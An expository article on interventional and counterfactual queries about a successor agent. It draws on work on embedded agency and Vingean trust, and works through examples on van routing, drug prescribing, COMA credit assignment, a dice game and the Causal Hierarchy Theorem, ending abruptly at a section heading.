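# What would have happened had a successor agent acted otherwise: interventional and counterfactual queries

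## Successor agents and the three kinds of causal question

A successor agent is an agent that an earlier agent has built, turned into or handed control to. An AI system creates one when it designs its own replacement. In a looser sense, a monarch who arranges the succession also creates one, as does anyone who leaves a decision to their future self. Someone then has to judge how the successor behaves. This evaluator, often the earlier agent itself, may ask what will happen if the successor acts differently, or what would have happened had it acted differently on a past occasion, given what it did and what followed.

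In the theory of causation, the two questions are of different kinds. Asking what will happen if the action takes a certain value is an *interventional query*. An evaluator can answer it with a causal Bayes net, a graph of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each variable. Asking what would have happened on a particular occasion had the action been different is a *counterfactual query*. Answering it usually requires a structural causal model, in which equations and unobserved noise determine what happens in each case. An evaluator can often estimate the probability tables from data without being able to determine the equations.

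### Why the earlier agent needs a model

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats the relation between an initial agent and its successor as a special principal–agent problem. The initial agent decides exactly what the successor looks like and wants it to serve the initial agent's goals, but the successor is much more intelligent and powerful. These agents are "embedded", meaning that they are parts of the world they reason about. An embedded agent's future self is one more part of its environment, so building a successor that shares its goals is much the same task as keeping its own goals stable.

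Their everyday example is a trip to a new city. The traveller plans the route in advance but not every step, and trusts the future self to work out the rest. This kind of trust, without a precise prediction of what the other agent will do, is called Vingean reflection. *New report* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares's argument that a self-improving agent needs it, because an agent that could predict its smarter successors' actions in detail would already be as smart as they are. The agent can't predict everything its successors will do, but it may still foresee some of their actions and have well-founded beliefs about the rest. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers did not know which moves it would play against Garry Kasparov. They knew how it searched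 through possible games, so they could justify believing that it would try to win.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) divides an agent into agent-moments, each a single decision at a single time, and defines trust between two of them, a *trustor* and a *trustee*. The trustor trusts the trustee if the trustor does not prefer to modify the trustee when given the opportunity. This definition is relative to a stated set of possible modifications. A set of properties "tiles" if earlier moments trust later ones with respect to changes that would break those properties. The trustor and trustee need not belong to the same agent, so the definition also covers a human judging an AI system.

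*Understanding Trust* adopts the Vingean Principle from earlier work by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. Under this principle, a tiling result has to allow for a trustor that cannot predict the trustee's choices. The paper's simplest theorem does poorly by this standard because its agent picks a whole policy, a complete rule from observations to actions, in one computation, leaving no separate later decision for it to trust. A more elaborate theorem does better because its agent knows only that each later choice will be whatever its decision rule ranks highest. But this theorem requires the strong assumption that the agent knows, or overestimates, how good the best later choice will be before it knows which choice that is. Demski and colleagues liken this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and they concede that the assumption comes close to violating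 the principle.

The rankings in these theorems are conditional expectations:

E(u | π∗(o) = a)

This is the utility u that the agent expects, on its prior beliefs, given that its policy π∗ responds to the observation o with the action a. The paper deliberately avoids an explicit treatment of time or causality, in keeping with updateless decision theory, the family of decision rules it studies. Under these rules, an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. According to Demski's *understanding trust project update*, the paper also makes the idealised assumption that self-modifications always work, which a later paper, *Communication & Trust*, relaxes by giving every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation.

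Conditional expectations may be enough for a trustor deciding whether to leave a trustee alone. An evaluator asking about a different action also needs to distinguish the action's effects from what tends to accompany it, which conditional expectations alone do not do.

### Three questions about one drive

Suppose an old route-planning program has handed a delivery van to a newer one and stays on to judge its drives. On each drive the traffic is heavy or light, the successor takes the motorway or the back road, and the van arrives on time or late. Call these the situation S, the action A and the outcome Y. Traffic influences both the choice of road and the arrival, and the road influences the arrival:

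S → A, S → Y, A → Y

A Bayes net consists of a graph like this one, without loops, and a probability table for each variable given the variables whose arrows point to it. Multiplying the tables gives the probability of any complete drive:

P(s, a, y) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(y | s, a)

Suppose traffic is heavy on half of all days. The successor takes the motorway on 90% of light days and 10% of heavy days. The chances of arriving on time are as follows.

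| Traffic | Motorway | Back road |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Heavy | 0.4 | 0.3 |

On one particular drive the successor took the back road (the actual action, a) and the van was late (the actual outcome, y'). The evaluator wonders about the motorway (the alternative action, a') and an arrival on time (y). Judea Pearl, in *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, sorts questions like the evaluator's onto a ladder with three rungs:

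- Association: how likely is a van to be on time, given that the successor took the motorway? P(y | a')
- Intervention: how likely is the van to be on time if someone sets the route to the motorway? P(y | do(a'))
- Counterfactual: the successor took the back road and the van was late; how likely is it that the van would have been on time by the motorway? P(Y_a' = y | a, y')

**Association.** The evaluator picks out the motorway drives from the records and counts. Nine in ten were in light traffic, so the answer is 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.4 = 0.85. The same calculation for the back road gives 0.35. Most of this 50-point gap comes from the traffic, because the successor tends to choose the motorway on days when any road is quick.

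A Bayes net without a causal reading can answer only the questions on this rung. Its arrows show one way to break a distribution into tables, and different arrows can represent the same distribution. The same probabilities also factor as P(y) · P(a | y) · P(s | a, y), with an arrow running from the arrival to the choice of road. This reversed net describes past drives just as accurately, so the records can't be used to choose between the two graphs. But anyone who took its arrows for causes would conclude that the choice of road makes no difference to the arrival, and would put the chance of being on time at 0.60 either way.

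**Intervention.** A causal Bayes net adds a claim about the world. Its arrows run from cause to effect, and each table describes a mechanism that stays as it is when someone interferes with another. The do-operator, written do(a'), relies on that claim. It replaces the action's own mechanism with a constant. As Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, explain, in a graph this means removing the arrows into the action, and in a system of equations it means replacing the action's equation and keeping all the others. For the van, the table P(a | s) drops out:

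P(s, y | do(a')) = P(s) · P(y | s, a')

Averaging over the two kinds of traffic gives 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.65 for the motorway and 0.55 for the back road, so the choice of road makes a difference of ten percentage points, not fifty.

P(a | s) no longer appears in the formula, so the evaluator can work out an action's effect without knowing how the successor chooses. This fits the Vingean Principle well, since in an interventional query the evaluator supposes the choice instead of predicting it. The evaluator can also use evidence that the action could not have affected. For example, if traffic was heavy that morning, the chance of being on time by the motorway is 0.4, and the query is still interventional. The sum requires that no unrecorded factor influence both the choice of road and the arrival. If the successor also reacts to black ice and the records do not mention ice, the figure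 of 0.65 may be wrong.

**Counterfactual.** The third question concerns a single drive whose result the evaluator already knows. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define the model it needs. A structural causal model has background variables, whose values come from outside the model; observed variables; one function for each observed variable; and a probability distribution over the background variables. Each observed variable v gets its value from its direct causes pa(v) and its share u of the background:

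v ← f(pa(v), u)

The background variables, or *noise terms*, stand for everything the model leaves out that still affects what happens in a particular run. When the graph has no loops, the values of the noise terms together determine the value of every observed variable.

The van example has three noise terms. The first is a fair coin that determines whether traffic is light or heavy. The second determines whether the successor follows its habit of taking the motorway in light traffic and the back road in heavy traffic, which it does nine times in ten. The third is the day's luck with lights, roadworks and parking, a whole number drawn uniformly from 1 to 10, where lower is luckier. In light traffic, the van is on time if this number is at most 9 on the motorway or at most 8 on the back road. In heavy traffic, the limits are 4 on the motorway and 3 on the back road. Averaging these equations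 over the noise reproduces the tables above exactly.

To answer the counterfactual query, the evaluator keeps only the combinations of noise that would have produced what happened, and asks in what share of them the changed action would have led to the other outcome:

P(Y_a' = y | a, y') = P(Y_a' = y, A = a, Y = y') / P(A = a, Y = y')

In heavy traffic, the numbers 4 to 10 make the back road late, and of these only a 4 would have meant arriving on time by the motorway. In light traffic, a 9 or a 10 makes the back road late, and only the 9 would have meant arriving on time by the motorway. The denominator, the probability of a late arrival by the back road, is therefore 0.5 · 0.9 · 0.7 + 0.5 · 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.325. The numerator is 0.5 · 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.5 · 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.05, so the answer is about 0.15.

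That is far below the interventional 0.65, because a late arrival by the back road is evidence of heavy traffic and bad luck, which would also have affected a trip by motorway. The successor's habits matter to the calculation again, because its choice of the back road is evidence about the traffic. In larger models, a twin network keeps track of the calculation by representing the actual and counterfactual worlds side by side with shared noise terms.

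The causal Bayes net could not have supplied the 0.15. Its table for heavy traffic gives the back road a 3 in 10 chance of being quick enough and the motorway a 4 in 10 chance, but doesn't show whether they would be quick enough on the same days. The equations above assume that whenever the back road would have been quick enough, the motorway would have been too. Other equations agree with every table but give different answers. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every structural causal model, answers on a lower rung do not determine all the answers on a higher one. Experiments do not generally solve this problem. The evaluator can send a thousand vans down the motorway, but cannot send the van that was late on Tuesday down it on that same Tuesday. Pearl makes the same point about drug trials, where nobody can re-run the trial on treated patients to see how they would have fared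 untreated.

### What "had it acted otherwise" holds in place

From here on, "had it acted otherwise" means that only the action differs and everything before it stays the same, including the traffic and the successor's code, goals and observations. In a counterfactual query, the noise terms also keep their values, even those whose effects appear only after the action.

A bet that Wang and colleagues borrow from an earlier textbook illustrates the difference between interventional and counterfactual queries. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. As an intervention, guessing tails instead of heads has no effect on your expected winnings, since either guess wins half the time. As a counterfactual, guessing tails would have won you $10,000, because the coin would still have landed tails.

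The phrase can also be read as asking what must have been true for the successor to act otherwise. *Embedded Agency* describes a person who knows they will take $10 over $5, tries to imagine taking the $5, and thinks "I'd have to be blind!" *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that would take its best action only if cosmic rays had struck its hardware. Conditional on taking that action, the agent believes it is damaged and would give up a good deal for a reset. Both inferences are reasonable responses to surprising news, but neither describes a consequence of the action. An evaluator who included them would rate a good choice lower because it was out of character. Cutting the action off from its causes excludes these inferences from the evaluation.

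Soares and Fallenstein think the cut leaves some problems unsolved, and two of their objections bear on successors. One is that an action arises from the workings of many transistors and is not a basic ingredient of the world. If some actions take more computation than others and the machine can overheat, a model that treats the action as a single node may leave out a side effect of choosing it.

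The other concerns copies. Two identical deterministic agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If we change one agent's action while the other's probability of cooperating stays fixed at p, cooperating yields an expected 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so defecting always looks better. But the two agents cannot act differently from each other, and mutual cooperation is the better of the two outcomes that can occur. Many decision theorists still endorse defection, while Soares and Fallenstein reject it. For a successor that runs in many copies, or whose programmers can predict it well, changing "the action alone" may describe an impossible situation. The causal reading still gives a definite answer in that case, but it is disputed whether that answer should guide the agent's choice.

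Few published examples explicitly involve a successor agent. Most of the worked cases below come from medicine, games and simulators, where a doctor, a player or a simulated clinician takes the successor's role. The calculations carry over because they depend on the action, its causes and its effects, not on who built the decision-maker. The available evidence may differ, since a hospital can seldom examine how a doctor decides, while an agent that wrote its successor's code may know a good deal about how the successor chooses. The late van example shows that such knowledge can matter when the question is counterfactual.

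## A treatment decision: three questions and three answers

For the first worked case, suppose the successor is a prescribing program that has taken over a hospital's patients from an older program. It withheld a drug from one patient, who died, and an evaluator at the hospital wants to know how likely survival is with the drug. Bareinboim and colleagues built a small structural causal model, with physicians as the prescribers, in which this question has three answers: 74% for association, 25% for intervention and 2% for the counterfactual.

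### The model

The hospital records three variables, each 0 or 1: the symptom Z (high blood pressure), the drug X and survival Y. Natural resistance to the disease also matters, but nobody can observe it. The model has four independent noise terms.

| Noise term | What a value of 1 means | Probability of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| U_R | The patient is resistant to the disease | 0.25 |
| U_Z | The patient, if resistant, shows the symptom | 0.95 |
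| U_X | The successor follows its usual rule | 0.90 |
| U_Y | Without the drug, this patient would survive if resistant and die if not | 0.70 |

Written compactly, the equations are:

Z = 1 if U_R = 1 and U_Z = 1; otherwise Z = 0

X = Z if U_X = 1; otherwise X = 1 − Z

If X = 1: Y = U_R

If X = 0: Y = 1 if U_R = U_Y; otherwise Y = 0

In this invented example, high blood pressure is a good sign because it reveals resistance to the drug's harmful effects. Only resistant patients have it, and nearly all of them do. The successor gives the drug to patients with high blood pressure and withholds it from the rest, but breaks this rule one time in ten. With the drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

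With R for resistance, the graph is:

R → Z → X → Y, R → Y

### Three groups of patients

In a population of 10,000 patients, the equations give these numbers on average:

| | Resistant | Not resistant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the drug | 2,150 (all survived) | 750 (all died) | 2,900 |
| No drug, survived | 245 | 2,025 | 2,270 |
| No drug, died | 105 | 4,725 | 4,830 |
| Total | 2,500 | 7,500 | 10,000 |

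Since the drug saves exactly the resistant patients, the chance of survival with the drug is the share of resistant patients in whichever group the question is about.

For the associational question, that group is the patients who received the drug:

P(Y=1 | X=1) = 2,150 / 2,900 ≈ 0.74

Among untreated patients, the survival rate was 2,270 / 7,100, or about 0.32. Anyone who compared only the two rates would think the drug raised survival by 42 percentage points.

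The interventional question is about giving the drug to everybody, so the group is the whole population:

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 2,500 / 10,000 = 0.25

If nobody received the drug, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others would survive, or 4,000 people in all. Giving the drug to everybody therefore lowers survival by 15 points compared with giving it to nobody. The drug looked beneficial in the records because the successor gave it mostly to people it could help.

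The counterfactual question concerns patients like the one who died. Writing Y₁ for what survival would have been with the drug, the answer is:

P(Y₁=1 | X=0, Y=0) = 105 / 4,830 ≈ 0.022

Knowing that the successor withheld the drug and that the patient died lowers this figure. A quarter of all patients are resistant, but only 350 of the 7,100 from whom the successor withheld the drug are, or about 4.9%, because the successor usually spots resistance through the symptom. Among those who died, the share falls to 2.2%, since resistant patients are less likely than others to die without the drug. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that the drug would have saved only about 2% of the untreated patients who died. They also run the query for the untreated patients who survived. Of these 2,270 patients, 245 would have survived with the drug as well, and the drug would have killed the rest, about nine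 in ten.

### Adjusting for the symptom

The evaluator cannot draw up the table above, because nobody records resistance. The second answer is still within reach. In a causal Bayes net that includes resistance, the do-operator gives:

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = Σ_r P(r) · P(Y=1 | X=1, r) = 0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0 = 0.25

This sum uses two tables that the evaluator does not have. Adjustment gets the same number from the recorded variables alone. It starts by splitting the patients according to the symptom z, and then simplifies the expression in two steps:

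P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P(z | do(x))

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P(z)

= Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z)

The first simplification is valid because the drug cannot affect a symptom that came before it. The second is valid because the successor's choice depends on resistance only through the symptom. Among patients with the same symptom status, whether the successor gave the drug depends only on U_X, which is unrelated to anything else about the patient. The records within each group can therefore be treated as if they came from a randomised trial.

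Bareinboim and colleagues state the general condition, known as the back-door criterion. An evaluator may adjust for a set of variables if the action affects none of them and if together they block every path between action and outcome that has an arrow into the action. The only such path here is X ← Z ← R → Y, and adjusting for the symptom blocks it, so the evaluator doesn't need to observe resistance.

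The records give these survival rates:

| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom (23.75% of patients) | 1 | 0.7 |
| No symptom (76.25% of patients) | 0.016 | 0.307 |

The 0.016 comes from the few resistant patients who never develop the symptom, 125 of every 7,625 symptom-free patients. Weighting each row by its share of patients gives 0.2375 · 1 + 0.7625 · 0.0164 = 0.25 with the drug, and 0.2375 · 0.7 + 0.7625 · 0.3066 = 0.40 without the drug. The associational figure of 0.74 comes from the same survival rates, wrongly weighted by how common the symptom is among treated patients. The successor's rule has made the symptom about three times as common among them as in the population.

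As with black ice in the van example, an unrecorded influence on both the choice and the outcome would make this result unreliable. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) gives an example from sport. Players near the goal shoot only when they are healthy, and they score with half of these shots. A coach who cannot see the players' health might expect an order to shoot to produce a goal half the time. If only half the players are healthy, the order would produce a goal a quarter of the time, because injured players never score. A player who learns from their own shots avoids this mistake because they know whether they were injured. An evaluator who judges a successor from its records may, like the coach, be unable to see something that affected both its choices and their outcomes.

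### Updating the noise, setting the action, recomputing the outcome

Adjustment does not answer the third question, which is about patients selected partly by what happened to them afterwards. Pearl's *Sufficient Causes* (2019) sets out his three-step procedure for such questions: abduction, action and prediction. The calculation for the late van can be split into these steps.

**Abduction** updates the distribution of the noise terms given the evidence. The four binary noise terms have sixteen possible combinations, and only four of these lead to an untreated patient who dies. Dividing the probability of each of these four by their sum, 0.483, gives the updated distribution.

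| U_R | U_Z | U_X | U_Y | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.023625 | 0.049 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.448875 | 0.929 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.003375 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.007125 | 0.015 |

The first two rows describe patients without resistance, for whom the successor followed its rule. The third describes a resistant patient who happened not to show the symptom. The fourth describes a resistant patient who did show the symptom, and for whom the successor broke its rule.

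The **action** step replaces the successor's equation with X = 1. The equations for the symptom and survival stay the same, as do the updated probabilities.

**Prediction** means solving the changed equations for each row. With X = 1, survival equals U_R, so the patient dies in the first two rows and survives in the last two. Adding the unrounded probabilities of those last two rows gives 0.0105 / 0.483, or about 0.022, which matches the result from counting patients.

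The noise terms were independent before the update, but in all four remaining rows U_Y is the opposite of U_R. An evaluator who updated each term separately and then treated them as independent would lose this connection. Losing it makes no difference here, because survival with the drug depends on U_R alone, but it can change the answer in other models.

The answer changes greatly if the evaluator also knows whether the patient had the symptom. A patient with the symptom was certainly resistant and would certainly have lived, so the successor's departure from its rule was fatal. For a patient without the symptom, the chance that they would have lived falls to 0.003375 / 0.475875, or about 0.7%. The 2.2% is an average of these two cases, weighted almost entirely toward patients without the symptom.

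Having the equations is a luxury. From the records alone, an evaluator could generally give only bounds on a counterfactual answer like this one.

### Which questions stay interventional

Much of what an evaluator wants to know about this successor does not require third-rung queries. Before prescribing, someone who has checked for the symptom can compare the two entries in the relevant row of the survival table. With the symptom, the drug raises the chance of survival from 0.7 to 1. Without the symptom, the drug lowers it from 0.307 to 0.016. These answers are still interventional because the treatment could not have affected the symptom, just as the action in the van example could not have affected the morning's traffic.

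Comparing policies is also interventional, even when a policy's choice of action depends on the symptom. The evaluator works out the survival rate for each symptom group under the policy, then averages the rates, weighted by group size. Treating everyone saves 25% of patients, treating nobody saves 40%, and the successor's actual behaviour, which breaks its rule one time in ten, saves 44.2%. Following the rule every time would save 47.1%. Bareinboim and colleagues cite the counterfactual figures as evidence that the prescribers "knew what they were doing", but this comparison already supports that verdict on their rule. There is a separate dispute over whether an evaluator ever needs the third answer to judge an action.

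To tell the two kinds of question apart, the evaluator can list everything that the question takes as given and check whether the action could have affected any of it. Pearl (2015), in *Conditioning on Post-treatment Variables*, explains why this matters by comparing two expressions that look interchangeable:

P(y | do(x), z) and P(y_x | z)

The first expression describes giving everyone x, selecting those who then have the value z, and looking at their outcomes. The second describes selecting those who have the value z now and asking what their outcomes would have been under x. The two expressions refer to the same people and have the same value if z was settled before the action, but they may refer to different people if the action affects z.

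In Pearl's example, schooling raises skill, and skill alone determines salary. Among people who reach a given level of skill, salary does not depend on how much schooling they received, so the first expression makes schooling look irrelevant to salary. But some people now at that level had no schooling, and they would be more skilled and better paid if they had gone to school. The second expression reflects this effect.

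The first expression becomes useless when the outcome itself is the evidence. P(Y=1 | do(X=1), Y=0) is the proportion of survivors among those who die when everybody is treated, which is zero for any drug. The evaluator is asking whether a patient who died without the drug might have survived with it, so the answer requires a joint probability for the same patient's outcomes under two different actions. The do-notation describes only one setting of the action at a time and cannot express this probability. As with the late van, no experiment could sample it either.

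A smaller example in *Sufficient Causes* shows how much the outcome can matter. There is a fire if someone strikes a match and oxygen is present. Separate fair coins determine each condition, so making someone strike a match causes a fire half the time. Now suppose we know only that there was no fire. Three equally likely combinations remain, and only one includes oxygen, so striking a match would have caused a fire with probability 1/3. If a single coin had determined both conditions, the absence of a fire would mean that there was no oxygen, and the probability would be zero. In either case, an experiment that made someone strike a match would produce a fire half the time.

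The test is slightly too strict because, as Pearl notes, conditioning on an effect of the action is harmless if that effect carries no information about the other causes of the outcome. For example, an invoice for the drug is an effect of prescribing it, but once the evaluator knows what the successor prescribed, the invoice adds nothing about whether the patient was resistant.

The successor's actual choice is a borderline case. Schulte and Poupart call a question a *what-if* query if it takes as given the actual action but not its outcome, and a *hindsight* query if it takes the outcome as given too. "The successor withheld the drug; what if it had given it?" is a what-if query. It has the form of a counterfactual, because it supposes one action while using another as evidence. Yet the evaluator can answer it from the records, by weighting the survival rates by how common the symptom is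 among untreated patients:

Σ_z P(Y=1 | X=1, z) · P(z | X=0) = 0.033 · 1 + 0.967 · 0.016 ≈ 0.049

If the evaluator knows the patient's symptom, the successor's choice adds no information, so the answer is the ordinary interventional one. Schulte and Poupart prove that this holds whenever the learner observes everything that influenced the action. Hindsight queries still require a structural model, even for an agent learning from its own actions. Experiments can help answer some of these queries. According to *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* (Yang and Bareinboim, 2025), a procedure called counterfactual randomisation can in principle sample the answers to what-if queries directly.

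### COMA's "counterfactual baseline"

A method with "counterfactual" in its name may still be used to answer an interventional question. A well-known example comes from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to increase a reward. When several agents share one reward, it is hard to tell which of them earned it. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem with an algorithm called COMA, which gives each agent credit by comparing its action with others it might have taken.

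COMA builds on an earlier idea called difference rewards, which compare the team's reward with what the team would have received if one agent had taken some default action. That usually requires extra runs of a simulator, and it is often unclear what the default should be. COMA instead trains a *critic*, a neural network that estimates the total future reward Q from the state of the world and the actions of all the agents. Let s be the state, b the other agents' actions, a the action this agent took, and h what it has observed and done so far. Its policy π gives the probability of each alternative action a'. The agent's credit, or *advantage*, is:

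Q(s, b, a) − Σ_a' π(a' | h) · Q(s, b, a')

The sum is the counterfactual baseline. It holds the state and the other agents' actions fixed and averages over every action this agent could have taken, including the one it took. All the agents act simultaneously, so this agent's choice could not have affected the state or the other agents' actions. By the test above, the question is interventional.

In the drug example, suppose a critic has learned the survival rates perfectly, and the successor withholds the drug from a patient without the symptom. The baseline is 0.9 · 0.307 + 0.1 · 0.016, or about 0.278, so withholding has an advantage of 0.307 − 0.278, or about 0.03. For a patient with the symptom, withholding has an advantage of 0.7 − (0.1 · 0.7 + 0.9 · 1) = −0.27. Both scores are sensible, but neither depends on whether the patient lives or dies. Individual outcomes help to train the critic,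 which averages over them, but COMA never uses a patient's death to update the probability that the patient was resistant.

This is not a defect for COMA's purpose, because the baseline makes learning less noisy without affecting, on average, the direction in which the policy changes. In tests on controlling units in the strategy game StarCraft, Foerster and colleagues found that COMA performed significantly better on average than other methods of its type. But an evaluator could not use COMA's advantage scores to determine whether a particular patient would have lived.

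Other work in reinforcement learning does use what happened afterwards. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trains a network to extract information from later events, as an implicit estimate of the noise. This information must not reveal which action the agent took, or the baseline that uses it would bias the learning. The method therefore trains a second network to check whether the action can be guessed from the extracted information.

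The same distinction applies to world models, which are learned simulators that predict how a situation will unfold. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that without a well-calibrated estimate of the hidden factors, a supposed counterfactual simulation is only "conditional generation with causal language attached". A simulator might produce two realistic histories of the patient who died, one without the drug and one with it. If the patient is resistant in the second history but not in the first, comparing them doesn't show what the drug would have done.

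## A game of chance: one Bayes net, many counterfactual answers

The evaluator at the hospital could work out the counterfactual answer because they had the equations. With only a causal Bayes net, an evaluator may be unable to narrow the answer down at all, even after unlimited experiments. In a casino game, for example, two dealers can work differently and still leave identical records.

### Two dealers, identical records

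The game comes from *What is a Counterfactual*, an introduction to the causal hierarchy posted on the forum LessWrong. The example first appeared in *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models* (Tavares, Koppel and colleagues, 2021), which presents a programming language for computing counterfactuals.

Mary names a number from 1 to 6, a dealer rolls a die, and Mary wins if her number is within 1 of the roll. Mary plays the role of the successor, and someone watching her is the evaluator. A bet on 1 or 6 wins on two faces of the die, so its chance of winning is 1/3. Any other bet wins on three faces, so its chance is 1/2. These are interventional answers, and an evaluator who knows the rules can give them even if Mary has only ever bet on 6.

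In one round Mary bets on 2 and loses, and the evaluator doesn't see the die. Would a bet on 4 have won? A bet on 2 wins on 1, 2 and 3, so the die must have shown 4, 5 or 6. Of these, a bet on 4 wins on 4 and 5, so the probability that it would have won is 2/3.

This calculation assumes that the die would have landed the same way whatever Mary bet. But suppose the dealer rolls with the left hand when a player bets on 2 and with the right when a player bets on 4. A bet on 4 would then have led to a different roll. Mary's loss carries no information about that roll, so the answer is the ordinary 1/2.

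The evaluator could send a thousand players to each dealer, tell them what to bet, and still not learn which dealer was which. At both tables, bets on 1 and 6 would win a third of the time, the other bets would win half the time, and every face would come up equally often. A camera on the dealer's hands would identify the dealer, but only by showing the mechanism.

Other mechanisms fit the same records and lead to more extreme answers. The dealer could be a machine that draws a number fairly but lowers it by one whenever the player bets on 4, turning a 1 into a 6. Another machine could raise the number by two for that bet, wrapping around from 6 to 1. Both still produce every number equally often.

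| Source of the number | What Mary would have faced with a bet on 4 | Chance that 4 would have won |
|---|---|---|
| Dealer who always uses the same hand | 4, 5 or 6 | 2/3 |
| Dealer who switches hands | A new roll | 1/2 |
| Machine that lowers the number by one | 3, 4 or 5 | 1 |
| Machine that raises the number by two | 6, 1 or 2 | 0 |

### The smallest example

Two variables are enough to produce the whole range of answers. Let the successor's action A and the outcome Y each be 0 or 1, with the graph A → Y. There are two noise terms, independent of each other and of whatever determines A. U is a fair coin, and R is 1 with probability r. The equation for the outcome is:

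Y = U xor (A and R)

"Xor" gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If A = 0, the outcome equals the coin. If A = 1, the outcome is the reverse of the coin when R = 1 and equals the coin when R = 0. R therefore determines whether the choice of action affects the outcome on this run.

| U | R | Y if A = 0 | Y if A = 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (1 − r)/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | r/2 |
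| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | (1 − r)/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | r/2 |

Adding up the rows in which Y = 1 gives the interventional answers:

P(Y=1 | do(A=0)) = (1 − r)/2 + r/2 = 1/2

P(Y=1 | do(A=1)) = r/2 + (1 − r)/2 = 1/2

Since r cancels, the causal Bayes net is the same for every r. Now suppose the successor chose A = 0 and the outcome was Y = 0. Only the first two rows fit, and only the second would have given Y = 1 under the alternative action:

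P(Y_{A=1} = 1 | A=0, Y=0) = (r/2) / (1/2) = r

The net is therefore consistent with any answer from 0 to 1. The action never affects the outcome if r = 0, whereas if r = 1 the other action would have reversed the outcome on every run. The average effect of the action is zero in both cases.

Mary's game has the same form if A stands for betting on 4 instead of 2 and Y for winning. The dealer who always uses the same hand corresponds to r = 2/3, the dealer who switches hands to r = 1/2, and the two machines to r = 1 and r = 0. Bareinboim and colleagues adapt an example of Pearl's, using the two extremes to describe a patient who took a treatment and died. In one model the patient would have died anyway, and in the other they would certainly have survived without the treatment. A court trying to assign blame would need to know which model was true, but a randomised trial would give the same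 results in both.

Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, measures how much information is missing in such cases. If r can be either 0 or 1 in each of m separate copies of this model, there are 2^m possible models. All of them predict the same results for every experiment that sets variables to fixed values, however many it sets. Identifying the true model takes m more bits, one for each copy. With 20 copies, there are more than a million candidates, and repeating these experiments can't eliminate any of them, although another kind of experiment can provide information about some counterfactuals. If each outcome may depend on any set of the actions, the missing information can grow with the square of the number of variables.

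### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

The problem is general and doesn't depend on the coin model's action having no average effect. This follows from the result about lower and higher rungs, which Bareinboim and colleagues call the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. They say that a higher rung *collapses* to a lower one, for a given structural causal model, if every model that agrees with the given model on the lower rung also agrees with it on the higher rung. If the counterfactual rung collapsed to the interventional one, experiments could answer every counterfactual query. The theorem states that the models in which any collapse occurs have measure zero.

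Here "almost all" means that the exceptions have measure zero. The theorem covers models without loops over a fixed, finite set of observed variables, each with finitely many values. Bareinboim and colleagues treat models that agree on every counterfactual as a single point in a space whose coordinates are probabilities. The points where a collapse occurs take up no volume in this space, just as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution would therefore have zero probability of showing a collapse. The counterfactual rung does collapse in some models, but the interventional rung never collapses to the associational one.

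The proof for the counterfactual rung takes two settings of the noise that lead to different outcomes and swaps those outcomes with a small probability. In the delivery van example, when traffic is heavy, the back road is quick enough if the day's luck is 1 to 3, and the motorway if it is 1 to 4. Swapping the motorway's results for 3 and 5 makes it quick enough on 1, 2, 4 and 5. That is still four numbers out of ten, so every probability table and the result of every experiment stay the same. But the back road is late on 4 to 10, and the motorway is now quick enough on two of those numbers instead of one. The chance that the late van would have been on time by motorway therefore rises from 0.15 to 0.095 / 0.325, or about 0.29. Such a swap is possible whenever each of the two actions could lead to either outcome.

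A set can have measure zero under one measure but not another, so some statisticians prefer a topological notion of "negligible". A set is *nowhere dense* if every open region contains a smaller open region that the set does not touch, and *meager* if it is a countable union of nowhere dense sets. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove a version of the theorem in these terms, showing that the collections of experimental results that would determine every counterfactual form a meager set.

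This version has a practical meaning because the open sets in their topology are exactly the hypotheses that data can verify. They call a hypothesis verifiable if some series of tests, using more and more data, accepts it with probability approaching 1 when it is true and with probability always below a fixed limit when it is false. The collapse set is meager, and the only open set inside a meager set is the empty one, so no part of the collapse set is verifiable. This holds even for a learner who receives a fresh sample from every conceivable experiment at every step and knows the order in which the variables occur.

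Experiments therefore cannot verify any assumption strong enough to turn experimental results into answers to arbitrary counterfactual queries. Ibeling and Icard illustrate the proof with two models that correspond to r = 0 and to a small positive r in the coin example. If an evaluator assumes r = 0 because it is simpler, no experiment could confirm that choice. Some critics conclude that such untestable answers are meaningless, an objection discussed in a later case.

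### Where the answer can still be known

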